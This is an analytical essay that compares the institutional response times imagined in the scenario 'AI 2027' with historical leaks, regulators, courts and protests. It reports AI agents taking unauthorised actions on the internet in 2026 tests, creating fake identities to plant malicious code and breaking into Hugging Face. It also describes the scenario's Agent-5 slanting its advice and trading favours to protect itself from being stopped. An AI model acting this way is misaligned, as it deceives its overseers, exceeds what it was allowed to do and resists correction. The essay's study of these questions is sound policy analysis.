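A regulator that already has the power to stop something doesn't have to wait for Congress. On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued emergency instructions to pilots nine days later but let the aircraft keep flying. That December its analysts estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix it.

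A second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, the European Union on 12 March, and the United States on 13 March, three days after the second crash and 135 days after the first.

The FAA had the same legal power after each crash. After the second, the similarities between the two made coincidence much harder to believe, and other countries had already acted. The FAA had certified the aircraft and worked closely with Boeing, which may have made it slower to accept that the design was at fault.

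The evidence against Agent-4 in October 2027 is weaker than the evidence the FAA had after the first crash, because nobody has died. The Oversight Committee is also at least as close to OpenBrain as the FAA was to Boeing, since OpenBrain's leaders sit on it.

Foreign regulators have less leverage over Agent-4 than they had over the MAX. China could close its airspace to an American aircraft, but it can't switch off a model in an American data centre. The European Commission responded to the incidents of 2026 with requests for information. Under the EU's AI Act, it can also make a developer withdraw a dangerous model from the European market. But in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain hasn't released its best models in Europe, so a withdrawal order would affect only its older products.

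Britain's AI Security Institute made the fastest official response of 2026, during its own tests of AI agents. On 28 July its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides its users' identities. The institute ended every test run and isolated the machines within an hour. By then, agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to *AI Security and Loss of Control*. One agent had created fake identities to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The institute could act so quickly because it didn't need anyone else's permission to stop the tests.

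American agencies mostly sought information or gave advice. By 15 October, 86 days after OpenAI's admission, the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent incidents. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the incident, so it wasn't purely a reaction. On 16 October three other agencies published ten voluntary practices for developers handling incidents during training and testing, such as keeping monitoring systems out of AI agents' reach.

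An intrusion in June into Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, led to a hearing in October, three to five months later. Much of the delay seems to have come before the public knew anything. OpenAI did not disclose until September that its models had broken into or probed Australian government websites, and it revealed another case on 2 October.

None of these inquiries stopped a training run. OpenAI and Anthropic presented their pauses that year as voluntary, though they may have hoped to avoid stricter rules.

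### Courts

*AI 2027* also treats the courts as too slow, which is fair if it means final judgments against large companies. Families, schools and states began a wave of lawsuits against social media companies in 2022. A trial of Meta opened four years later, on 18 August 2026, and the company settled after eight days, agreeing to pay up to $17.1 billion and limit teenagers' use of its platforms at night, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). In April 2025, a judge found that Google had broken competition law in its advertising business, but she didn't decide on remedies until September 2026, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

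Judges are much faster when someone asks them to block a new government measure, as the steel companies did in 1952 and Anthropic did in March 2026. They can also issue temporary orders against a company. In September 2026, Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. A judge who granted such a request could affect a company's work within weeks, but the plaintiffs in *AI 2027* would have nothing to take to court until the memo leaked.

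Courts could also hinder a slowdown. In September 2026 four paying users sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming the companies were breaking competition law by slowing down together. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's rivals agree to give up their projects, so customers might well make the same complaint.

### Summits and treaties

European leaders can meet within a month of a crisis. Leaders of the countries that use the euro gathered in Paris 27 days after Lehman's bankruptcy, and leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, met in Washington 60 days after it. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, EU leaders held an emergency summit the same day.

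It is harder to get Israel, Russia, India and China to back the same demand. Britain took nearly five months to arrange the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China and India attended, and the participating governments signed a statement about the risks of AI, but it didn't call for a pause. The governments in *AI 2027* have a simpler reason to agree: they are all behind the United States and would lose little from a pause. That makes their demand more believable, but it also gives Washington an excuse to ignore it.

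Treaties take longer because each side wants to know that the other isn't cheating. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in August 1963, a little over nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. They had been negotiating since 1958, and they left out underground tests because they never agreed on inspections for them. In the slowdown ending, American and Chinese engineers think in December 2027 that they can monitor a deal, but neither government trusts the technology to stop the other from cheating. The treaty comes in July 2028, slightly faster than the test ban did.

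| Step | *AI 2027* | Historical case | Story-to-history ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| News story to a summons from Congress | At most 30 days | Facebook in 2018, 6 days | At most 5 |
| Crisis to a summit of European leaders | At most 30 days | Euro countries in 2008, 27 days | At most 1.1 |
| Crisis to a wider summit | At most 30 days | G20 in 2008, 60 days | At most 0.5 |
| Crisis to a treaty | 6–8 months | Test ban in 1963, about 9 months | 0.7–0.9 |

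### Could Congress act in time?

In the race ending, the decision window closes one to three months after the leak, depending on the exact dates. A law passed as quickly as the bank rescue would arrive in time, and one passed as quickly as the Patriot Act probably would too. *AI 2027* is therefore wrong to rule out Congress on speed alone. Its stronger reasons are that Congress knows little about Agent-4 before October and that the president doesn't want lawmakers' help.

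Congress could improve its chances by passing something like the FRONTIER Act before the crisis. The executive branch could then suspend Agent-4 within days, using a power over AI like the FAA's over aircraft. But the administration would still decide whether to use that power, and in the race ending the president turns down a pause even when China offers one.

Waiting also makes Congress less likely to act at all. By December 2027 its most powerful members can consult Agent-5, which has begun trading favours with politicians and slanting its advice to protect itself. A bill to stop Agent-5 that reached the floor in January would need votes from members who were taking its advice.

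## Whistleblowers and leaks

In *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the safety team's memo about Agent-4 circulates inside OpenBrain in September 2027. Congress learns about Agent-4 only because an insider leaks the memo, which appears on the front page of the *New York Times* in October. The scenario calls this person a whistleblower but gives no name, job or motive.

A real disclosure takes several steps. An insider has to see the evidence, decide to speak and find a journalist or an official who will listen. The journalist has to check the material, and editors have to agree to publish it. Only then can outsiders start to believe it, and after that an institution has to act. For Congress and the public, recognition lag is all the time that passes before they believe the disclosure.

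*AI 2027* leaves out most of the steps between the memo and the newspaper article. They take at most 60 days, from 1 September to 31 October, and probably far less, since the Oversight Committee also has to form and vote in October. The story about competing AIs allows about ten days. The *Times* also has to check more than the memo, because its article cites tests of Agent-4's skill at persuasion, biological weapons and office work. The White House then takes a share in running the company before the month ends.

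### Four leaks and their dates

Daniel Ellsberg, a military analyst, gave the *New York Times* a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War, later known as the Pentagon Papers. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, was one of several people who told the *Times* that the government was listening to Americans' international calls without warrants. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied its internal research, including findings that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies.

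| Step | Pentagon Papers | Wiretapping | Snowden | Haugen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider's first step | Starts copying, 1 October 1969 | Phones the *Times*, spring 2004 | Writes to a journalist, 1 December 2012 | Talks to a reporter, December 2020 |
| Publication | 13 June 1971 | 16 December 2005 | 5 June 2013 | 13 September 2021 |
| Time to publication | 20 months | About 20 months | 6 months | 9 months |
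| First formal response | Court halts publication, 15 June | Senate hearing, 6 February 2006 | House hearing, 18 June | Senate hearing, 30 September |
| First change in conduct | None clearly due to the leak | Court supervision, January 2007 | Limits on searching phone records, 17 January 2014 | Facebook pauses Instagram Kids, 27 September |
| Federal law | None directly | July 2008 | June 2015 | None in the first three years |

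Ellsberg spent more than a year trying to get members of Congress to release the papers before he turned to Neil Sheehan of the *Times* in March 1971. The newspaper then took about three months to check and prepare some 7,000 pages. Snowden lost time because the first journalist he wrote to didn't set up encryption software for months. The first article came out two days after they met in Hong Kong.

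The wiretapping story was ready in October 2004, just before a presidential election. The editors held it for 14 months after the White House told them that publishing it would help terrorists. They ran it when one of the reporters, James Risen, was about to reveal the programme in a book.

A short memo should be quicker to publish than 7,000 pages. In May 2017 Reality Winner, another NSA contractor, printed a single classified report on Russian hacking and mailed it to *The Intercept*, a news site. The site asked the NSA about the report and published it 27 days after she printed it. At that pace, a memo written in September could easily be in a newspaper in October.

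*AI 2027* doesn't mention the White House asking the *Times* to delay the story, although officials could argue that China is only two months behind. If the editors held it as long as they held the wiretapping story, readers would learn of Agent-4 in December 2028. Going to court would gain the government much less time. In 1971 judges stopped the *Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers for 15 days, but other newspapers printed parts of them in the meantime, and the Supreme Court then ruled for the press.

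### What happened after publication

The government acted quickly on the Pentagon Papers, but mostly against the people who had revealed them. Within 82 days of publication, men working for the White House had burgled the office of the psychiatrist treating Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the papers. The leak had a much less visible effect on the war. American troops had been leaving Vietnam since 1969, and the last combat troops left in 1973. Congress limited the president's war powers that November, but the secret bombing of Cambodia and the Watergate scandal probably influenced that decision at least as much as the leak did.

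President Bush confirmed and defended the wiretapping the day after the article appeared. The programme continued for about a year before the administration put it under a court's supervision. The leak led to a new law, but not the kind its sources had wanted. In July 2008, 31 months after publication, Congress permitted much of what the *Times* had exposed and protected the phone companies from lawsuits.

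Snowden's disclosures led to the clearest reform of the four. On 24 July 2013, 49 days after the first article, the House rejected a proposal to stop the mass collection of phone records by 217 votes to 205. In January 2014 President Obama required the NSA to get a court's approval before searching the records. Congress passed the USA Freedom Act in June 2015, two years after the leak, when the programme's legal basis was expiring and members had to hold a vote. The NSA stopped the mass collection that November.

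Haugen testified in the Senate 22 days after the first article. By then Facebook had already paused its plan for a children's version of Instagram. It could do that alone and had little to lose, because it hadn't launched the product. The Senate passed a bill on children's online safety by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House didn't vote on it before that Congress ended. Meta, as Facebook's parent company is now called, agreed to limit teenagers' use of its platforms at night in the settlement of August 2026, almost five years after the leak.

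In three of these cases the leak embarrassed the government, so the officials who had to respond were defending their own conduct. The White House in *AI 2027* has an easier task, because it can blame OpenBrain. The Haugen leak is the better match in this respect, because Congress could blame Facebook and did. However, the government had no contract through which it could change how Facebook was run.

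### Insiders at AI companies

Kokotajlo had been a whistleblower himself before he wrote about one. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that when he left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The press reported on these agreements in May, and within about a week OpenAI was telling former employees that it wouldn't enforce them. As with Instagram Kids, the company could make the change without anyone else's consent.

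In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wanted companies to let staff take concerns anonymously to boards, regulators and independent experts. Sayidali and colleagues explain that existing law was little help because it protects people who report illegal acts, and the risks the signatories feared weren't illegal.

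California passed a partial remedy in September 2025, almost 16 months after the letter. Its law protects employees who manage the most serious risks at leading AI developers if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced that May, would go further by covering current and former staff and contractors who reasonably believe that a company has failed to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the bill as still pending on 5 November 2026, although Grassley had tried in late September to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent.

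Neither measure would protect someone who gave a memo to the *New York Times*, but they could make a leak unnecessary. If a member of OpenBrain's safety team could safely send the memo to a Senate committee in September, Congress might see it several weeks earlier. A separate federal law already protects employees of defence contractors who report serious dangers to Congress or an inspector general. It may not cover OpenBrain, whose "other transaction" agreement with the Pentagon falls outside many of the usual rules for government contracts.

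#### Warnings without documents

Jacob Coxon, who worked on the first stage of training new models, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI, and said both were "gambling with our lives". International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* reported that his posts drew nearly 76 million views within hours. Senator Ted Cruz called the posts "highly concerning" on television the next day.

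Coxon leaked no documents, and his main claim was a prediction. People seem to have listened because of the timing. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* found that the reaction was broader than the reaction to earlier statements by AI company staff. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, had resigned in February with a letter warning that the world was in peril, but the public did not yet know of any break-ins by AI agents. By September, OpenAI had admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and METR had published its account of how they did it. Coxon resigned 13 days after METR's report came out, and Hindustan Times quotes him describing the report as a moment of shock.

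Much of the political response was renewed support for existing bills. California's governor signed a law on AI auditors the day after Coxon resigned, but the legislature had already written it. A week after the resignation, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. On 1 December, 84 days after Coxon spoke out, Trahan was still rewriting the FRONTIER Act.

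Congress may be able to rely less on the press in future. Lau and colleagues describe a new House caucus of more than two dozen members that plans to use its contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to work out what happened in an AI incident.

#### Warnings that stayed inside

Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to say the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a *New York Times* report, executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could come out on time. The emails might have helped to prevent the attack, but the public didn't learn of them until 29 September, more than two months after it.

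*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar had written to OpenAI about its security before the emails came to light, but the company's reply of 31 August didn't mention them. On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent 11 sets of questions, to be answered by 13 November, and asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

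A leak about GPT-6 Astra is closer to the one in *AI 2027*, since it concerned a secret design that could make a model harder to control. On 1 September 2026 The Information, a technology news site, claimed that a new technique made Astra more powerful but its reasoning less visible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused", though he too worried about a race to build models that nobody could monitor. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an article by three whistleblower advocates, says that OpenAI's own paper described Astra as harder to monitor.

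OpenAI responded to the article by looking for its source. Security staff asked three researchers who worked on safety to unlock their personal phones, and the company fired them on 1 October, 30 days after the article appeared. The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and the outside researcher whom investigators suspected denies passing any to The Information. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a safety proposal with that researcher. OpenAI maintains that they broke its rules. The leak led to their dismissal but did not delay the model.

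### A technical memo as evidence

The first Snowden article was based on a secret court order requiring a phone company to hand over its customers' records. Readers needed no expertise to understand the order, and the government effectively confirmed it within a day. The memo about Agent-4, by contrast, interprets odd test results and warns of what the system might do. Outsiders can't repeat the tests without access to Agent-4, and OpenBrain can honestly call the results inconclusive.

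In June 2022, a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, made a similar disclosure when he told the *Washington Post* that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. He published conversations with it as evidence. The story received worldwide coverage, but most experts rejected his interpretation. Google fired him the following month, and no regulator intervened. His claim was much weaker than the safety team's, but in both cases readers could see the evidence and still not know what it meant.

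The leaked memo proves that OpenBrain has a secret system far ahead of anything it sells, and that its own researchers are afraid of it. That is enough to cause front-page coverage, subpoenas and fury among allies who thought they had seen the best models. It isn't enough to show that Agent-4 is misaligned, the question that splits the Oversight Committee. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's leaders shut the system down because outside specialists find better evidence than the newspaper had.

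### Obstacles to a leak

OpenBrain dismisses or sidelines AI safety sympathisers in May 2027 because they might become whistleblowers. This would remove some likely sources, but only those the company could recognise in advance. Ellsberg, Tamm and Snowden all leaked despite having been given security clearances. Ellsberg had helped to plan the Vietnam War and supported it before he turned against it. An OpenBrain engineer with no interest in AI safety in May could feel very differently after reading the memo in September.

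People who lose their jobs can also speak more freely. The three OpenAI researchers published an open letter a week after their dismissal. OpenBrain's former staff couldn't reveal much about Agent-4, which didn't exist when they left, but they could put a worried colleague in touch with a reporter. OpenAI's search for leakers didn't stop other employees from speaking anonymously to the *Times* for its article about the ignored emails.

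Few people know enough to leak anything. In January 2027, only 200 OpenBrain employees and 50 government officials have full knowledge of Agent-2. A leaker is easier to find in a small group. Only six people had printed the report that Reality Winner leaked, and the FBI arrested her within days of learning about the leak. But she had mailed the report weeks earlier, so the arrest came too late to prevent publication. The source could also be one of the 50 officials, whom OpenBrain can't fire.

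Surveillance is a more serious problem for the plot. By August the government is wiretapping OpenBrain's employees, and by September Agent-4 is monitoring the company's network for suspicious traffic. If someone emailed the memo about Agent-4's misalignment to a reporter, Agent-4 might see it. *AI 2027* doesn't explain how the whistleblower avoids this. The whistleblower might photograph a screen and meet a reporter in person. Agent-4 might also let the memo go, because blocking it would look like more evidence of misalignment.

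### Time to publication and time to effect

The ratios below use the longest gaps that the story's dates allow.

| Step | *AI 2027* | Historical case | Story-to-history ratio, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo or insider's first step to publication | 60 days | Pentagon Papers, 620 days | 0.1 |
| | 60 days | Snowden, 186 days | 0.3 |
| | 60 days | Reality Winner, 27 days | 2.2 |
| Publication to a change in conduct | 30 days | Limits on searching phone records, 226 days | 0.1 |
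| | 30 days | Instagram Kids, 14 days | 2.1 |

*AI 2027* gives a believable time to publication. It is much shorter than in the four famous leaks, but those insiders mostly had large collections of documents, and editors or politicians delayed two of the leaks. One person with a short memo could reach the front page within a month. However, these cases include only insiders who leaked, and nobody can count those who kept quiet. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and no newspaper revealed the bomb before Hiroshima, although Soviet spies had learned a great deal about it. A leak in October 2027 could therefore happen as fast as the story describes, but it would take some luck for anyone to leak at all.

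*AI 2027* allows too little time between the leak and its effects if the leak alone has to cause them. Companies have made small concessions within two weeks of bad publicity, and the quick fixes in the race ending are concessions of this kind. Governments took at least seven months to change their own conduct after these leaks, and the two new surveillance laws took two years or more. At the pace of Obama's response to Snowden, the White House would begin to restrain OpenBrain between mid-May and mid-June 2028. The president in the story can move faster because he already wanted more control and has a contract to amend, so an Oversight Committee in October is plausible. None of the four leaks is a precedent for shutting down a company's most valuable system in the month of the leak.

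## Public opinion and protest

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, public anger helps persuade two members of the Oversight Committee to change sides within a month of the leak. But people can dislike AI for years while worrying more about the rent, and someone who thinks AI is the country's worst problem may never go to a march. Dislike usually builds slowly, whereas opinions about which problem matters most can change within weeks if something terrible happens. Protests depend on organisers as well as opinion, so a country can have huge marches about a problem that few people rank first.

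### What Gallup asks

Gallup, an American polling company, has been asking people since the 1930s to name the country's most important problem. Between 1 and 19 July, Gallup (2026) asked, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer without a list of options, and Gallup sorts the replies under headings. Some people name several problems, so the replies in September 2026 added up to 133%.

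It is hard for a new issue to register on an open question like this, because someone who would tick "very worried" in a survey about AI isn't counted if inflation comes to mind first. In spring 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues pointed out that only 1% of Americans had named climate change the month before, although many more worry about it. The environment, including climate change, was still at 1% in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* in September 2026.

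Gallup has no separate heading for AI. The nearest, "Advancement of computers/technology", also stood at 1% that September and had not been higher since at least November 2025, according to a May poll report by Gallup (2026). Some answers about AI may be under other headings. Another 1% of people named unemployment or jobs, and 5% gave non-economic answers that fitted no heading. Even if all of these people had AI in mind, the total would be only about 7%.

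### The numbers in the story

Kokotajlo and colleagues make several claims about the public that pollsters and reporters can check. In late 2026, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington, many of them afraid for their jobs. By July 2027, 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove, a net approval of −35%. In August, net approval is falling towards −40%. After the leak in October, 20% name AI as the country's most important problem.

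After publication, the host of the YouTube channel AI Explained argued that Kokotajlo and colleagues had underestimated how unhappy people would be about AIs that can hack on their own. Kokotajlo and colleagues stood by their forecast that only 4% of people would name AI in Gallup's poll in 2027, because they expected the most frightening capabilities to stay secret and thought the poll's results were hard to change.

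Taken literally, 4% for the whole of 2027 contradicts 20% that October. The two figures fit if 4% describes the months before the leak, when the public hasn't heard of Agent-4. The leak ends the secrecy, but the share of people who rank AI above every other concern would still have to rise by about 16 percentage points in roughly a month.

| Claim | Date in *AI 2027* | Latest comparable figure | Real events compared with the story |
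|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 protesters in Washington | Late 2026 | 200–400 in San Francisco, July 2026 | Far behind |
| 4% name AI as the top problem | 2027, before the leak | About 1% name technology, September 2026 | Behind, with some months left |
| OpenBrain's net approval is −35% | July 2027 | OpenAI's was −24%, spring 2025 | Roughly on course |
| 20% name AI as the top problem | October 2027 | About 1% name technology, September 2026 | Depends on a leak or similar shock |

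The approval figure is the easiest to believe, because OpenAI would have to lose only 11 points in a little over two years to match it. Attitudes to AI in general were already nearly as bad in 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, found that 39% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good and only 9% thought the opposite. The share who thought it did more harm had fallen from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, so the 2026 rise mostly reversed two years of improvement.

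Young adults have changed their minds much faster. The share of people aged 18 to 29 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. In *AI 2027*, one American in ten, mostly young people, considers an AI a close friend by July 2027. That could be consistent with the polling, since Gallup notes that young people have become more negative about AI even as they adopt it.

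The same survey found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, but hardly anyone named jobs as the country's top problem that September. Most people expect the damage to come later. The unemployment in *AI 2027* might not change that view much, because by October 2027 the rate has risen by one point in a year but is still within its historic range.

### How fast a problem can rise

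Answers to Gallup's question can change very quickly after a shock. Hardly anyone named terrorism in early September 2001, but 46% did in October, after the attacks of 11 September. Over the same weeks, mentions of economic problems fell from 39% to 20%. Mentions of the coronavirus rose from 13% in March 2020 to 45% in April. Answers can also change quickly without a national catastrophe. Gallup (2026) found that mentions of immigration doubled between January and February 2026 and were almost back to their old level by April.

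| Trigger | Problem named | Before | Next reading | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Terrorism | Under 1% | 46% | About 46 |
| Spread of COVID-19, spring 2020 | Coronavirus | 13% | 45% | 32 |
| Leak in *AI 2027* | AI | About 4% | 20% | About 16 |
| Immigration news, early 2026 | Immigration | 10% | 20% | 10 |
| Lehman's bankruptcy, September 2008 | The economy | 60% | 69% | 9 |
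| OpenAI's admission, July 2026 | Computers and technology | Under 0.5% | 1% | Under 1.5 |

The rise in the story is about a third as large as the one after 11 September 2001 and half as large as the one in April 2020, but it follows a milder event. Thousands of people had died in the 2001 attacks, and by April 2020 most Americans were under orders to stay at home. In the story, readers of the *New York Times* learn in October 2027 that a computer system might be dangerous.

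Snowden's leak is a closer match, and it doesn't seem to have made people less concerned about other problems. Economic problems accounted for 53% of answers in Gallup's poll in early June 2013, just before the first article, and 52% in July. This evidence is indirect, but a rise in concern as large as the one in 2001 would have shown up in these figures.

The incidents of 2026 had little effect on Gallup's question either. After OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the technology heading reached 1% in August and stayed there in September. Gallup started its September interviews a week before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. If the interviews lasted as long as July's, many took place after his warning had spread. The August and September polls were too early to show any effect of OpenAI's later pauses or its disclosures about government websites.

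A leak could have a larger effect if people were already frightened. In the story about competing AIs, the hospital deaths frighten people before the memo comes out. *AI 2027* has only job losses and a general suspicion of technology companies. That is little to frighten people beforehand, so the historical readings suggest a figure well below 20% in the first month.

If Gallup interviewed people from 1 to 19 October 2027 and the article about the leak appeared on the 10th, nearly half of them would answer before it came out. About 35% of the rest would have to name AI for the average to reach 20%. The story doesn't attribute the 20% to Gallup, so it may come from another company's quick poll at the end of the month.

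### The marches of 2026

The largest American march against AI development in 2026 seems to have taken place in San Francisco on 11 July, the day OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) put the crowd at about 400. rf-news' *San Francisco* estimated about 350 and called it the biggest protest of its kind in American history, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* gave a lower figure in its headline. The highest estimate is 4% of the size of the crowd in *AI 2027*. The organiser, Michaël Trazzi, had called his previous protest, which nearly 200 people attended in March, the biggest AI safety protest in the country's history.

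The protests didn't clearly grow after the public learned about the break-ins. Zougla's *Σαν Φρανσίσκο* (2026), a Greek report that draws on the news agency AFP, counted about 150 people outside OpenAI's headquarters on 14 November. The protesters wanted the American and Chinese presidents, who were due to meet the following week, to negotiate a ban on superintelligence. The organisers had announced rallies in about 20 cities, so the total may have been higher than in July.

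More than 300 people marched past AI companies' London offices in February, according to Yeni Safak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*, and "hundreds" came to another British march in November. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising about $81 billion. Elbadil's Arabic-language report *احتجاجات في نيويورك وسان فرانسيسكو تزامناً مع طرح أنثروبيك المالي الضخم* (2026) described protests coinciding with the sale, with about 30 people outside the Nasdaq stock exchange in New York and roughly three times as many in San Francisco.

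Someone could still organise a march of 10,000 in Washington before the end of December, but the movement would have to grow about 25-fold. It would probably also need a different cause. Trazzi's group asks the head of each leading company to promise a pause if all the others do the same. That is a sensible answer to the problem of competition, but most people would not travel to Washington for it. The marchers in *AI 2027* are afraid of losing their jobs. In 2023 about 11,500 Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days, partly to limit studios' use of AI, and won some protections. Pay was at least as important to them, so the strike was not simply an anti-AI protest, but it suggests that unions could fill a large march more easily than AI safety groups could.

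A large protest doesn't require a high Gallup reading. In September 2014, more than 300,000 people joined a climate march in New York, although only a few per cent of Americans named the environment as the top problem at the time. The story's 10,000 protesters are therefore compatible with a reading of 4% or less. However, climate campaigners had decades to build organisations that could draw large crowds, while most of the groups protesting against advanced AI are only a few years old.

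### Will the public stay calm?

Max Harms thinks *AI 2027* expects too much of the public. Harms is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, he argues that people rarely change their whole outlook without a big event, and that even ChatGPT's release persuaded most of them only that AI was "probably important". He expects the best models of 2027 to cost thousands of dollars a month, so few people will use them at full strength. Others will see demonstrations but can dismiss them as faked. He predicts that most people will find excuses for thinking either that AI will never be good or that strong AI won't change anything.

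Harms expects that when the leak comes, respectable commentators will call the newspaper's story exaggerated, OpenBrain's publicists will contest it, and the president will do something else that fills the news. He takes the 20% figure to mean that "the vast majority of people still aren't taking it seriously".

If 20% of Americans named AI as the country's most important problem, as they do in *AI 2027*, the public would be taking AI very seriously. In September 2026 the most common answer was the government and poor leadership, at 30%, followed by the cost of living at 13%, so AI would have come second. People who name another problem may also be worried about AI. More than half of Americans didn't name terrorism in October 2001, and few of them can have been indifferent to it.

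The 2026 data support Harms on priorities and protest. AI agents attacked a real company and their developer admitted it, but the share of answers under the technology heading in Gallup's poll barely changed. The evidence is against his prediction that AI companies would be more popular than they are in the story. The share of Americans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% in a year. He also predicted that basically only alignment researchers would care when AI agents tried to escape their data centres in 2027, but senators, regulators and much of the press cared about the 2026 incidents.

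Events in 2026 provided an unusually direct test of AI Explained's prediction that hacking would cause discontent. In the story, most of the AIs' hacking ability is secret, which is one of the two reasons for the 4% forecast. OpenAI's agents became notorious within days, yet the share of people naming technology stayed around 1%. The channel may be right that more people dislike AI because of such incidents, but a yearly survey can't show whether the break-ins caused the dislike, and fear of losing jobs is an obvious alternative explanation.

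So far, the public dislikes AI more than Harms expected but has done less about it than AI Explained feared. That might change if people could see a model taking their own jobs, but nobody had released such a model by the autumn of 2026. In MIRI's essay, Harms also thinks that by September 2027 a sizeable part of the public might believe AIs are people who deserve rights. A headline about a dangerous secret AI could then divide the public, with some people demanding Agent-4's release.

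### From opinion to policy

The nuclear freeze movement shows that a popular demand may achieve little when the president opposes it. In April 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, published a call for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. On 12 June 1982 up to a million people marched in New York for disarmament. Polls generally found that about 70% of Americans favoured a freeze.

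The House narrowly rejected a freeze resolution that August and passed a weaker one in May 1983, almost eleven months after the march. The Senate voted it down in October. President Reagan opposed the freeze throughout and won reelection in 1984 with 49 of the 50 states, so many people who agreed with the movement must have voted for him. In December 1987, five and a half years after the march, he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union to eliminate one class of missiles. The movement may have helped, but the arrival of a new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, probably mattered more.

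This is a good precedent for the race ending, in which most Americans support talks with China but the president refuses them. In the slowdown ending, the treaty comes eight to ten months after the backlash, about a seventh of the time between the New York march and the 1987 treaty. The shorter time is easier to accept because fear of war does more than public opinion to bring about the agreement in the story.

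Protest worked much faster against the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), a copyright bill introduced in the House on 26 October 2011. Internet companies and campaigners feared that it would let the government block whole websites. On 18 January 2012 Wikipedia and Reddit shut down for a day in protest, and Google collected millions of signatures. Two days later, 86 days after SOPA was introduced, congressional leaders postponed it and its Senate counterpart, and neither came to a final vote.

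The protesters had advantages that opponents of OpenBrain would lack. They controlled some of the most popular websites in the world, so people who had never heard of the bill noticed the protest at once and could look up their representatives. They also wanted Congress to do nothing, which is easier to achieve than getting it to act. In October 2027 the public wants the government to interrupt a project that is already running, and the companies with the largest audiences have billions invested in AI.

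Even so, two days is a useful figure for the Oversight Committee, because its members, like the politicians of 2012, can change their votes as soon as they feel enough pressure. In the slowdown ending, only two of them have to switch. They wouldn't have to wait for a law or for a majority of the country to rank AI first. They would probably vote before Gallup published any polling done after the leak, so they would judge what the public wanted from headlines, phone calls and the protesters outside the building.

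## Why authors give institutions these speeds, and what critics say

The two Oversight Committee members who change sides have only days to do it, because so much else has to happen in October 2027. That haste comes partly from what Kokotajlo and colleagues believe about governments and partly from how they wrote the story.

### Fitting people around the AI

Agent-4 appears in September, and Agent-5 starts work inside OpenBrain in November. After that the committee sees only the evidence that Agent-5 lets through, so it has just the few weeks between the two to vote on honest evidence. Kokotajlo and his co-authors couldn't easily have given the committee longer, because with a progress multiplier of about 50, OpenBrain would make about four years' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress in one extra month of debate.

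A story with two endings also needs somebody to choose between them. A 6–4 vote is easy to follow, and switching two votes produces the other ending with little else changed. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, challenged a critic to write a three-to-five-page alternative scenario, with one page for "the branching point".

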